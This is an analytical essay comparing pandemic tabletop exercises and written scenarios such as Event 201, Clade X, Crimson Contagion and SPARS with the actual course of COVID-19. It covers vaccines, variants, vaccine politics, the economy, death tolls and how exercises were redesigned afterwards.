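The closest these exercises came to a lockdown order was the Massachusetts quarantine that the Clade X players considered taking over. Their briefing described a federal quarantine on that scale as unprecedented and listed what the federal government would have to arrange, including food and water, medical care, legal hearings for the people confined, and rules on how much force to use. The designers were thinking of soldiers or marshals guarding an infected area, but in the spring of 2020 whole countries were told to stay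 at home, and most people complied without guards. Toner told Axios that one big difference from what the team had envisioned was "the degree of social distancing which has been possible".

The exercise designers anticipated most of the measures but badly underestimated how many a government might impose at once, on how many people and for how long. They also gave little thought to lifting them. Crimson Contagion ended while cases were still rising, so nobody had to decide when schools should reopen. In the United States, many states tried to reopen their economies in the spring and early summer of 2020, and daily cases broke records through much of July. England began a second national lockdown on 5 November.

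### Disaster law

In one passage of the Crimson Contagion report, HHS came close to a forecast, writing that a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act was "unlikely" because it expected the president to decide state by state as governors asked. On 13 March 2020, Trump declared an emergency for every state at once. The Congressional Research Service (2022) calls this the first nationwide declaration a president had made unilaterally under the Act. Trump soon issued the first major disaster declaration for an infectious disease.

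HHS noted in its report that the president can legally act without a governor's request when the emergency is primarily a federal responsibility. But it misjudged the politics because it relied on precedent, and the only precedents were two small declarations for West Nile virus. One event can't show that "unlikely" was a bad estimate, but the case suggests that officials judged what a president would do in an extreme crisis by what presidents had done in mild ones.

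HHS's finding that nobody knew whether HHS or FEMA was in charge held up much better. Five days after the emergency declaration, Trump told FEMA to lead the federal response, which the agency was not known to have done before for a public health incident. The exercise had tested the reverse, with HHS leading and FEMA supporting, and afterward HHS asked for more authority.

### Leaders who overrule their health agencies

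The Nature review's headline says that two decades of exercises "failed to account for Donald Trump". Confusion arose in most of the exercises, but according to the review none had explored what would happen if a White House sidelined its own public health agency. An unnamed scientist with decades in the American public health system compared the country to a car with fuel and working brakes whose driver did not want to use it. In March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings, while the administration told the public that the virus was less dangerous than health experts said. In July four former CDC directors wrote that the administration had silenced the agency, revised its guidelines and undermined its authority.

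This omission is serious because nearly everything else in the exercises depends on leaders wanting to act. Think Global Health points out that two decades of preparedness work had stressed the need for high-level political leadership, but recommending good leadership is different from rehearsing what a health agency should do without it.

The president in Clade X repeatedly overrules the advisers for political reasons, so the review slightly overstates its case when it suggests that nobody had imagined a leader who ignored advice. However, that president is stricter than the advisers about travel and never stops the CDC from speaking. A milder disease is also easier for a leader to play down. The disease in Clade X kills about one in ten of the people it infects, and a president who called it harmless would soon lose credibility.

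Designers can reply that an exercise needs cooperative players. Sun describes the Clade X players as current and former high-ranking officials reacting to a script they had not seen. Such people agree to spend a day on an exercise because they already take pandemics seriously. If one of them dismissed the outbreak, the others would learn little about vaccines or quarantine. A government department would also find it awkward to write a scenario in which its own president is the main obstacle. Inglesby told Stern that too many exercises avoid demoralising participants when they should push them to the point of failure. Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University, however, warned that people disengage if an exercise overwhelms them.

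That reply explains the omission but does not fully excuse it. Nobody played the president in Clade X, so the designers could have scripted a president who dismissed the threat without needing an uncooperative player. The players could then have worked out what governors, hospitals and the CDC should do. After Crimson Contagion, HHS made a similar suggestion when it recommended that future exercises examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics", but it did not say which aspects.

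Even so, the exercises missed more important things than defiant leaders. The test-kit failure began inside the CDC, and the FDA's rules helped prolong it. Scientific American's account does not describe Trump overruling either agency. In Britain, Hallett found that ministers had not challenged their experts enough in the years before the pandemic, and that "groupthink" often undermined the advice they received. A British exercise in which the prime minister ignored the scientists would have prepared the country for the wrong mistake, because the scientists' own plan was part of what had to change in 2020.

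## Vaccines, variants, deaths and the economy beside the exercises, late 2020 to 2023

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 2 December, 326 days later, the British medicines regulator authorised a vaccine from the American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The FDA followed nine days later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Russia and China had approved their own vaccines for some uses by the summer of 2020, before large trials had shown whether they worked.

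In *The Atlantic*, Stern listed several later events that the "war-gamers" had misjudged, including the speed of vaccine development, new variants, the length of the pandemic and the political backlash against vaccines and masks. He was judging role-plays and did not discuss the two written coronavirus scenarios, SPARS and the German Modi-SARS, which are more accurate on most of these points.

### A vaccine in eleven months

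| Scenario or event | Wait for a vaccine |
|---|---|
| Event 201 | None in the first year; the medical briefing expected it to take years |
| Clade X | Players expect one 11 to 14 months in; the first one fails, and there is none by month 20 |
| Modi-SARS | About three years |
| SPARS | About nine months after the first American deaths |
| COVID-19 | Just under 11 months from genome to British authorisation |

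*The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2017) is the only exercise in which a vaccine arrives faster than the real one did, and the drug company has a large head start. In the scenario, a livestock company has been vaccinating cattle and pigs in South-East Asia against a closely related coronavirus since 2021. The US government pays another company to adapt that vaccine for people, and the first ten million doses are due six months later.

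No such animal vaccine existed in 2020, but scientists had years of unfinished work on SARS and MERS. That work was one of the main reasons COVID-19 vaccines were developed so quickly, though Event 201's briefing on medicines had treated it as a reason for pessimism. Researchers had already learned that a vaccine should target the spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter cells, and that two small changes would hold the spike in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

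The second reason was messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make the spike, so its developers need only the genetic sequence, not the virus itself. The American company Moderna settled on its design two days after the genome came out, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before, so an exercise designer who assumed in 2019 that one would work at the first attempt would have looked reckless.

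Governments also paid companies to take risks they would normally avoid. The American programme Operation Warp Speed spent more than $10 billion, partly on making doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but in July 2020 the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded, and Germany supported BioNTech directly.

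Companies usually finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next. In 2020 they overlapped the stages, and regulators read the data as it arrived. The spread of the virus then sped up the last stage. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers, and by mid-November 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. With groups of equal size, that makes the vaccine about 95% effective (1 − 8/162). If the United States had controlled its epidemic better, those 170 cases would have taken longer to appear.

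The exercises' hosts and players had asked for some of this. Clade X's hosts wanted vaccines within months instead of years, and Event 201's players proposed relaxing non-essential rules on vaccine development, according to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*. Jane Halton, one of those players, chaired the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?* quotes her as saying that "we're missing something in the architecture" for viruses without a vaccine. So the specialists knew what would speed up vaccine development, but underestimated how much governments would do once a pandemic had started.

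The exercises' pessimism about vaccines was largely right for the first year. Well under 1% of the world's people had received a dose by the end of December 2020, so planning for a year without a vaccine would have been correct. The failed vaccine in Clade X was also plausible, since Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, abandoned both of its COVID-19 candidates in January 2021. The exercises were wrong about the second year, when doses became plentiful in rich countries.

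The exercises were much better at predicting who would get those doses. Players in Atlantic Storm and Clade X had argued over whether countries with vaccine would share it, and Scientific American had already listed "a scramble for vaccines" among the scenarios' correct predictions. Rich countries bought most of the early supply in advance. In January 2022, more than a year after the first authorisation, the WHO said that over 85% of people in Africa had not had a single dose. SPARS also covers this inequality, but oddly has American college students refuse the vaccine until everyone in the world can have it.

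### Variants and the length of the emergency

The Event 201 scenario ended at 18 months, with the pandemic slowing but expected to continue until there was a vaccine or 80 to 90% of people had been exposed. Stern comments "If only" after quoting this part of the scenario.

In mid-2021, 18 months in, the real pandemic was speeding up again. Scientists in England had identified the Alpha variant in late 2020. Delta, which spread even more easily, caused a devastating wave in India in spring 2021 and then displaced Alpha almost everywhere. In November 2021 southern African scientists reported Omicron, which readily infected people who had already had COVID-19 or been vaccinated, although vaccination still protected well against severe illness.

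Variants kept the pandemic from ending as expected. An epidemic stops growing when the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R0. CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), last updated in March 2021, put R0 at 2.5, which gives a threshold of 60%. Estimates for Delta were around 5, which raises the threshold to 80%. The formula also assumes that immune people stay immune, but Omicron could reinfect them, so the population never reached a point at which the virus died out.

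The CDC said its planning figures did not reflect the impact of new variants, and it referred modellers to the research literature for newer estimates. It was writing 14 months into a real pandemic, when Alpha was already spreading in the United States. It is therefore not very surprising that the people who wrote a three-and-a-half-hour exercise in 2019 also left variants out.

In 2012, German planners wrote a scenario called Modi-SARS, in which the virus mutates and causes three waves over about three years. It is the closest match to the later pandemic in any of these documents. But the planners got the order of events wrong. Their scenario ends when a vaccine arrives, whereas Delta and Omicron spread after vaccines had arrived.

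SPARS also lasts a long time, from October 2025 to August 2028, though it has no variants. A vaccine shortage outside the United States is enough to keep the disease going. The WHO's international emergency for COVID-19 lasted a little over three years, from January 2020 to May 2023. Two groups of planners therefore got the length roughly right, while the exercises with players stopped at about half of it. A game that lasts a morning or a day can't easily convey what three years of a pandemic does to people's patience, and a designer has little reason to extend the story once the main decisions are over.

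Stern is a little hard on Event 201, whose designers correctly expected growing immunity to end the worst of the pandemic. In December 2022 the WHO estimated that at least 90% of the world's people had some immunity from infection or vaccination, and five months later it declared the emergency over. COVID-19 kept circulating but killed a much smaller share of the people it infected. The designers did misjudge how long this would take and how completely immunity would stop infection.

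### Vaccine refusal and the two American parties

Schoch-Spana and Brunson's team sketched four possible worlds from two trends, people's access to information technology and how far society was breaking into separate groups. They set SPARS in the world they called the "echo chamber", where nearly everyone is online and many people listen only to those who agree with them, but they had not set out to predict a political split.

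In that scenario, the groups that distrust the vaccine form a "super-group" that shares messages and holds protests at vaccination sites. They include some Muslims who believe the vaccine is unclean because an earlier version was used on pigs. By August 2026, 68% of Americans have seen a post or comment against the vaccine. After the pandemic, conspiracy theorists claim that drug companies created the virus or that it escaped from a government laboratory.

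Schoch-Spana and colleagues had therefore described organised resistance to a coronavirus vaccine about three years before such a vaccine existed. Stern's claim holds for the exercises with players, in which people mostly want more vaccine than they can get, but not for everything experts had written.

The party split over vaccination in SPARS is the opposite of the one that occurred during COVID-19. In the scenario, nurses and doctors in Milwaukee refuse to work because they are not among the first in line for the vaccine, and the state promises them doses. Republicans elsewhere in Wisconsin see this as liberal politics and stop following their health departments online. Up to this point the scenario resembles what happened. But Republicans in Congress support an antiviral drug after a former Democratic president hesitates to recommend it, and Republican voters end up among the groups with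 the highest vaccination rates, while some of the lowest rates are in San Francisco and Boston.

In the real pandemic, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had received at least one dose by the autumn of 2021, according to surveys by KFF, an American health research organisation. Black Americans had been slower to get vaccinated at first, as SPARS would suggest, but by then their rate was close to that of white Americans. Researchers at Yale later compared death records with voter registrations in Ohio and Florida. They found that once every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republican voters than among Democratic voters.

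The SPARS scenario anticipated that people might judge a medicine by which politicians recommend it. For a time in 2020, the real partisan split even leaned in the direction it described. President Trump, a Republican, was promising a vaccine before the election, and Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said in October that she would take one if doctors advised it but not on Trump's word alone. The parties' positions then changed when the government changed. It would have been useful for a health official in 2019 to know that support for a medicine could become partisan, but probably no one could have known which party would support it.

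SPARS is also too optimistic about how vaccine refusal ends. In the scenario, a leading opponent changes her mind after antibiotics save her son from pneumonia, officials collect similar stories and place targeted advertisements online, and opposition to the vaccine falls by 23%. In the United States during COVID-19, the partisan gap in vaccination lasted well beyond the first campaign and reappeared with booster doses.

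### The recession and the recovery

Event 201's economic scenario was far too gloomy. According to Diplomatic Courier, players were told that world output would be 11% lower after one year and 25% lower by the second, and that financial markets were in free fall. Freethink also reports the 11% figure. World output actually fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, which put it above its pre-pandemic level.

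Economists had come closer to the actual outcome more than ten years earlier. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) compares two of their studies of influenza pandemics with what happened.

| Estimate | Assumed fall in output | Fall in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, moderate pandemic | 2% of world output | About 3% |
| World Bank, severe pandemic | 4.8% of world output | About 3% |
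| US Congressional Budget Office, severe pandemic | 4.25% of American output | 3.5% |

In the World Bank's moderate pandemic scenario, about 14 million people died, not far from the real toll over two years. The match is impressive but partly luck. The Bank's economists did not imagine governments closing much of the economy and then borrowing enormous sums to support it, which had large, opposing effects.

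A scenario written for insurers and other large companies came close as well. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2020) describes an invented influenza from São Paulo, first used several years before COVID-19. It kills only about one in 300 of the people it infects, but 19 to 25 million people die, and the world loses between $7 trillion and $17 trillion of output over five years. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the cumulative loss from COVID-19 would reach $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Companies use such scenarios to see whether they could survive a bad event. Making the event too extreme would defeat that purpose, although a designer who wants to frighten politicians has an incentive to do so.

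Share prices did go into free fall, for about a month. On 17 March 2020, CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2020) called it the fastest American stock market collapse on record. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about a third of its value between 19 February and 23 March, but was back at a record high by 18 August. In November, the *DERA Economic and Risk Outlook* (2020) from the SEC, the American markets regulator, found that financial markets had almost fully recovered in eight months, although output was still below its earlier trend.

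The situation began to improve when central banks and governments intervened. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero in mid-March and began buying bonds on a huge scale. On 27 March Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's American output, which sent money to households, paid extra unemployment benefit and lent to firms that kept their staff. Many European governments paid part of the wages of people who couldn't work. By the autumn of 2021 the IMF had counted nearly $17 trillion of such support around the world, most of it in rich countries. The money kept closed businesses from going bankrupt and their workers from falling behind on rent, so when restrictions eased, firms could reopen and customers had money to spend.

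Two other things limited the economic damage, according to the statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Digital connections let much of Britain's service economy carry on from home, and the rules governments had imposed on banks after the 2008 crash helped keep the pandemic from becoming a financial crisis too. The statement calls this a case of governments preparing to "fight the last war", which for once helped.

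Event 201's players said that governments and the World Bank should borrow heavily in the short term and spend the money first on ending the pandemic. They considered a large rescue, but not one on the scale that followed, and the designers' figures did not allow for a rescue to limit the economic damage. However, the exercise's disease was far deadlier than COVID-19. With 7% of infected people dying, many workers would have stayed at home whatever the government paid, and output might well have fallen by more than 3%.

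### Counting the dead

By the end of 2021 governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. The WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, put the figure at 18.2 million. Both had to fill gaps with statistical models, because many countries do not register every death. Much of the uncertainty concerns India, whose government rejected the WHO's estimate of 4.7 million deaths there.

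The table compares these estimates with the scenarios. A ratio above one means the scenario's toll was higher than the real one. The WHO estimated 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021. The calculation gets totals for 18 and 20 months by spreading the 2021 deaths evenly over the year, and it scales IHME's total in the same way. This probably understates the real tolls slightly, because India's worst wave came in the first half of 2021.

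| Scenario | Scenario toll | Horizon | Real toll | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 201 | 65 million worldwide | 18 months | 10 to 12 million | About 5 to 7 |
| Clade X | 150 million worldwide | 20 months | 11 to 14 million | About 11 to 13 |
| Modi-SARS | At least 7.5 million in Germany | About 3 years | About 160,000 registered deaths | About 47 |
| Cygnus | 200,000 to 400,000 in Britain | Not fixed; two years used here | 149,000 to 169,000 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
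| Crimson Contagion | 586,000 in the United States | Not fixed; two years used here | 930,000 to 1.13 million | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| British worst case for a new disease other than influenza (2019) | 200 in Britain | Not fixed; two years used here | 149,000 to 169,000 | About 0.001 |

Germany's figure is the official count, because the WHO and IHME estimates of excess deaths do not cover a third year. For the first two years, the WHO estimates 122,000 excess deaths and IHME estimates 203,000, so an excess-death estimate for all three years would not change the comparison much.

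The scenarios' death tolls were too high by a factor of up to nearly 50 and too low by a factor of up to about 800. The underestimate is more serious, because British officials used their reasonable worst-case scenario to decide what to prepare for. With a real toll about 800 times higher, it failed at that purpose. The designers of Event 201 and Clade X wanted a disaster that would hold an audience's attention, and never said that theirs was likely. The Crimson Contagion figure of 586,000 deaths is also a less serious error, since HHS used it to test procedures. But the United States passed that number of registered deaths in May 2021, from a disease that many people had spent the previous year comparing to influenza.

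The real tolls would also have been higher if people had done nothing. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimate that changes in behaviour and the vaccines together saved close to 800,000 American lives. Caution kept many people from catching the virus before a vaccine was ready, but without a vaccine it would mostly have postponed infections. Adding those lives to the roughly 1.1 million US deaths officially attributed to COVID-19 by the spring of 2023 gives about 1.9 million, more than three times the toll in Crimson Contagion.

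This is a model's estimate of something that did not happen, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is still evidence against a claim by Eric Toner, who directed Event 201. He told Gizmodo that the players could have done nothing to help, because action taken after a real pandemic starts also makes little difference. The WHO found that Australia, New Zealand and Japan had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021, while Peru had one of the world's highest rates of excess death. Island geography and wealth explain some of that difference, but government policy surely explains a good deal too.

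Atkeson and Kissler argue that the change in behaviour was surprisingly large and long-lasting compared with past influenza pandemics and the models built on them. People avoided one another for far longer than planners expected, often without being ordered to. No exercise had prepared officials for a public that would cooperate for a year, or for the anger that built up over that time among people who wanted to stop.

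The risk of dying from COVID-19 rose steeply with age. In March 2021, the CDC's best estimates were 20 deaths per million infections among children and 90,000 per million among people aged 65 and over, 4,500 times as many. In the Modi-SARS scenario, older patients were also more likely to die, but the gap was only fiftyfold, with 1% of sick children and half of older patients dying. In SPARS, children are more vulnerable than adults, and parents of young children campaign for the vaccine.

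A large share of the people who died were care home residents, as the local officials who took part in Exercise Cygnus had feared more than three years before the pandemic. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, at first without having to test them. By mid-June more than 19,000 care home residents in England and Wales had died with COVID-19. Researchers disagree about how many of them caught the virus from discharged patients rather than from staff.

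Event 201's designers had worried most about the crowded cities of poorer countries. "When the disease got into those places, we could see it would explode," Toner told Nautilus in March 2020, when the news was mostly about China and Europe. According to the WHO, 53% of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were in lower-middle-income countries such as India. Official counts missed many of these deaths because those countries registered so few of them.

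### Scoring the features

The last table rates whether the exercises foresaw the main features of COVID-19 covered here and in the account of its first months. "Foreseen" means the feature appeared in a specific form in at least one exercise with players. "Partly" means it appeared in a weaker or different form, or only in a written scenario. The rule is generous because one match among many exercises is enough. Someone else could reasonably rate several features one step higher or lower.

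Six of the 15 features from 2020 count as foreseen, five as partly foreseen and four as missed. Of the 11 later features, two count as foreseen, six as partly foreseen and three as missed, so Stern was right that the exercises did worse on the later years.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **First months** | | |
| Travel restrictions that leak | Partly | Clade X had them, but its experts and Event 201's hosts assumed that bans would nearly always fail |
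| Shortage of protective equipment | Foreseen | Crimson Contagion identified the causes |
| Overcrowded hospitals | Partly | They filled up but coped better than in Clade X |
| Disputes between Washington and the states | Foreseen | Most American exercises had them |
| Confusion over whether HHS or FEMA leads | Foreseen | Crimson Contagion |
| Emergency declaration for the whole country | Missed | HHS thought it unlikely |
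| Widespread false information | Foreseen | Event 201 |
| Faulty test kits, and rules that blocked other tests | Missed | Designers treated tests only as scarce goods |
| Spread before or without symptoms | Partly | Clade X had mild cases; only SPARS had spread before symptoms |
| Masks for the general public | Missed | Masks appeared as scarce equipment |
| School closures and working from home | Foreseen | Crimson Contagion |
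| National stay-at-home orders | Partly | Players discussed the separate measures, on a smaller scale |
| Deciding when to lift restrictions | Missed | The exercises ended too early |
| Leaders who sideline their health agency | Partly | Clade X's president overrules advisers but takes the disease seriously |
| Danger to care homes | Foreseen | Cygnus |
| **Later years** | | |
| Vaccine within a year | Partly | Only in SPARS, with a head start |
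| Unequal sharing of vaccine | Foreseen | Atlantic Storm and Clade X |
| Variants and reinfection | Partly | Only in Modi-SARS |
| Emergency of about three years | Partly | Only in Modi-SARS and SPARS |
| Organised refusal of vaccines | Partly | Only in SPARS |
| Lower vaccination among Republicans | Missed | SPARS had the reverse |
| Long-lasting changes in behaviour | Missed | Planners expected people to tire sooner |
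| World recession | Partly | Event 201 made it nearly four times too deep |
| Quick recovery with government support | Missed | Event 201 had output still falling in the second year |
| Much higher risk for older people | Partly | Only in Modi-SARS, with too small a gap |
| Heavy toll in poorer countries' cities | Foreseen | Event 201 |

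## What the exercises changed, and how they were redesigned, 2020 to 2026

Organisers hold exercises mainly to improve the response to a real outbreak, so an exercise could have been worth holding even if it predicted little of COVID-19. The players might have fixed a procedure before they needed it, or met the people they would later have to phone. The evidence for such effects is thin, and the best of it comes from South Korea.

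### South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam

In an exercise on 17 December 2019, two weeks before China disclosed the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, about two dozen South Korean specialists discussed a fictional family who develop pneumonia after a trip to China, where an unidentified disease has appeared. The disease soon spreads to the family's colleagues and the medical staff treating them. One of the experts involved said the exercise led directly to tools that the country used less than a month later, according to Shin's March 2020 Reuters article, *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*.

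The timing was lucky, but the subject was a sensible choice. South Korean health officials held a tabletop exercise every quarter, according to The Japan Times (2022). They had good reason to worry about pneumonia from abroad, having overhauled their response to new diseases after the 2015 MERS outbreak, which killed 38 people. An agency that rehearses plausible threats this often will sometimes choose a scenario close to what then happens.

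The claim about the tools rests on one participant's account, and the agency's own account complicates it. In Shin's article, the experts develop an algorithm, or fixed series of steps, for finding the pathogen in response to the scenario. But *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020), by Kim, Jang and colleagues, dates the algorithm to a task force in April 2018, 20 months before the exercise. The task force sorted unknown diseases into five groups by symptoms and listed the known pathogens that laboratories should rule out for each. If every test came back negative, the scientists would know the pathogen was new.

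The December exercise therefore seems to have practised a method that already existed. That would still have been useful, since laboratory staff used the method on travellers from Wuhan within weeks. The large American exercises lacked this kind of practice because their designers assumed that a working test would exist. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020. South Korea authorised its first commercial test on 4 February, before American laboratories received the CDC's faulty kits.

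However, the scale of South Korea's testing depended on private companies and on a rule, introduced after MERS, that let regulators authorise tests quickly in an emergency. The exercise, an afternoon's discussion in December, could not have produced either, and at most it saved the laboratories some time at the start.

Taiwan had drilled for outbreaks every year since SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003. On 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms, and by the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths among more than 23 million people. Vietnam, whose health ministry had run a three-day full-scale exercise in 2018, recorded 35 deaths.

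These results can't show that the exercises worked, because all three places had also lived through SARS or MERS. A frightening outbreak can lead a government to hold drills, but also to build isolation wards, change the law and keep experienced staff, and it makes people quicker to wear masks. Any of these other effects could explain the low death tolls without the drills. Taiwan is also an island, which made its borders easier to control.

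Past experience wasn't enough by itself, though. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet more than 15,000 Canadians died of COVID-19 in 2020. Early success didn't last everywhere, either. Taiwan's drills had prepared it to keep a virus out, but not to limit deaths once one was spreading. Its death toll passed 14,000 by the end of 2022, mostly after the Omicron variant arrived, when many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated.

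### Findings without follow-up

Britain and the United States held some of the largest exercises of the decade but gained much less from them, because an exercise can only improve a response if someone with a budget does the work afterwards. British officials never finished the quarantine plan that the players in Exercise Alice had asked for. HHS confirmed in 2019 that it lacked the authority and money to lead a pandemic response, which was too late to get either before COVID-19.

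The same problem appears in much poorer countries. Copper and colleagues, who reviewed exercises that the WHO supported between 2016 and 2019, describe carrying out the recommendations as a "persistent challenge". They reported that countries had used exercises to strengthen testing and to detect COVID-19 cases early, but their review relied on the exercise reports and had no separate data on whether performance improved. Their caution on this point is to their credit, since most of the team worked for the WHO, which promotes exercises.

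They also collected 42 reviews of responses to real emergencies, nearly all of them epidemics. Comparing the two sets shows which subjects the exercises neglected.

| Subject | Share of 56 exercises that tested it | Share of 42 real-event reviews that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with the public | 86% | 93% |
| Surveillance | 55% | 88% |
| Care for patients | 52% | 98% |
| Laboratories | 43% | 83% |

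The reviews of real events covered more subjects on average, 5.8 against 4.6, which explains part of the difference but not why the gap is small for communication and so large for laboratories. A group around a table can easily practise drafting a press statement, but it can't test a blood sample. The neglect of testing that Kelly Wroblewski noticed in American exercises was apparently common elsewhere too. The WHO figures provide almost no information about the United States, because more than half of the reports came from Africa and the only one involving the Americas was a global exercise with 33 countries.

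Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from a real outbreak. Bourrier and Deml (2022), in *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, describe how governments responded to the 2009 swine flu pandemic with plans written for a severe pandemic, then found it hard to scale them down when the disease turned out to be mild. Official reviews later concluded that the world had overreacted. Bourrier and Deml think these criticisms, together with budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis, help explain why countries were unprepared in 2020.

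### Testing the Global Health Security Index

Researchers can't separate the effect of preparedness from everything else by comparing a handful of countries, so they turned to the Global Health Security Index. NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, scoring 195 countries on 140 questions about topics such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9.

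Bourrier and Deml point out that both countries then had some of the worst excess mortality. That is fair when they are compared with other rich countries, though Peru, Bulgaria and Russia lost a much larger share of their people. Judging the Index requires looking at all the countries it ranks.

In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a large international group of researchers, compared 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They used estimates of total infections instead of counts of positive tests. They looked separately at how many people became infected and what share of the infected died, and adjusted both for conditions that a government can't quickly change, such as the age of its population.

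Preparedness scores had no meaningful relation to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries in that share, while most of the differences in infection rates remained unexplained. Countries where more people trusted the government or one another tended to have fewer infections and, if they were middle-income or rich, to vaccinate more people.

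The researchers estimated that if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, the world might have had 40% fewer infections (uncertainty range 24% to 51%). For trust in government, the figure was 13%. Both figures assume that trust causes lower infection rates. But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and no one can run an experiment to isolate the effect of trust. The 40% figure therefore suggests that trust may matter a great deal, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much.

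In a 2023 reanalysis in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues judged the Index more favourably. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected from its age structure. Suppose that, at a reference country's death rates for each age group, an old country would have 1,000 deaths and a young one 500. If the old country has 2,000 excess deaths and the young one 1,000, both get a ratio of 2.

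Countries with higher scores had lower death ratios, even after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income. The coefficient linking the score to the death ratio was −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Higher scores in each Index category they reported, including prevention, detection and response, were also associated with lower death ratios.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, it appeared with IHME's estimates of excess deaths but not with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries without good death records, IHME predicts excess deaths partly from the quality of their health care, which the Index also measures, so some of the relationship could come from how IHME filled the gaps. Second, the team included Jennifer Nuzzo, who had helped create the Index, and people from NTI.

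The *Lancet* study also adjusted for age and under-reporting, but the two studies measured different outcomes and got different answers. The more favourable answer depends on the source of its death estimates. A modest benefit from preparedness is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither study isolates the effect of exercises, which account for only one of the Index's 34 indicators.

### Actors with bird flu

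Researchers can learn more about exercises by watching what people do in them. In unannounced drills in the first half of 2026, American health authorities sent professional actors pretending to have bird flu symptoms into 69 emergency departments, urgent care centres and clinics in New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* gives the results of all 73 drills.

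Staff screened the patient for symptoms in 93% of the drills and recorded recent travel in 80%, but asked about exposure to bird flu in only 10%. They isolated the patient in 71% of drills, taking a median of 11 minutes against a target of 10. They wore all the recommended protective equipment in 25% of drills.

In a tabletop exercise, most of these clinics would probably have said that they would ask about birds and put on the right equipment. The surprise visits show how far such answers can be from practice, six years after COVID-19 began. To measure whether training helps, the authorities could train half of the clinics, chosen at random, then send the actors back to all of them and compare the two groups. This would cover only the first few minutes of an outbreak, but it would be better evidence than exists for any of the famous exercises.

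### New scenarios after COVID-19

Designers began revising tabletop exercises before the pandemic was over. According to Stern, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped run an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2022 about developing a vaccine quickly for an imaginary virus and sharing it fairly. The centre had current and former ministers deal with false information and public resistance to measures such as distancing at a meeting in Brussels later that year. The Brussels exercise also took account of how governments treat expert advice, one of the main omissions from exercises before 2020.

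The new exercises also have a different purpose. Before COVID-19, organisers often wanted to convince people that a pandemic could happen. Now they have to convince people that the next one may be different, for example with a virus that mainly harms children or attacks the nervous system. This turned out to be hard. Eric Toner told Stern that some players in Brussels "kept coming back to" what their countries had done about COVID-19.

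Tom Inglesby's proposal to exercise "to the point of failure" addresses another weakness. Suppose a health department can trace 500 contacts a day. If an exercise gives its staff 300, they will succeed and learn only that their limit is at least 300. To find the limit, the organisers have to keep adding contacts until the system breaks, and then see which part broke first. Alice, which had 650 possible contacts in total, stopped well short of that. Nuzzo replied that people have to build up to such a load, as they would in weight training. Organisers can do both if they repeat their exercises, which few did before 2020.

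Other designers have tried to stop experts from agreeing too easily. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) reports on two Dutch tabletop exercises held in April and May 2024, with 22 and 19 experts. In the scenario, a bird flu that is severe in children starts in the Netherlands. Biomedical experts and experts on society first drafted their advice separately, then discussed it in mixed groups that also included economists.

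The separate teams disagreed about how urgent the situation was and even about what the best and worst cases would look like. The mixed groups found things that each discipline had overlooked, and argued at length about closing schools. However, the mixed discussion always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. Schreijer concludes only that combined advice "may have an added value".

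Hallett recommended that the British governments regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders who attack a plan and the evidence behind it. A red team reading the 2011 influenza strategy might have asked why officials had given up on containment before an outbreak had begun. But officials may not act on a red team's criticism, just as they may not act on the problems players raise in an exercise.

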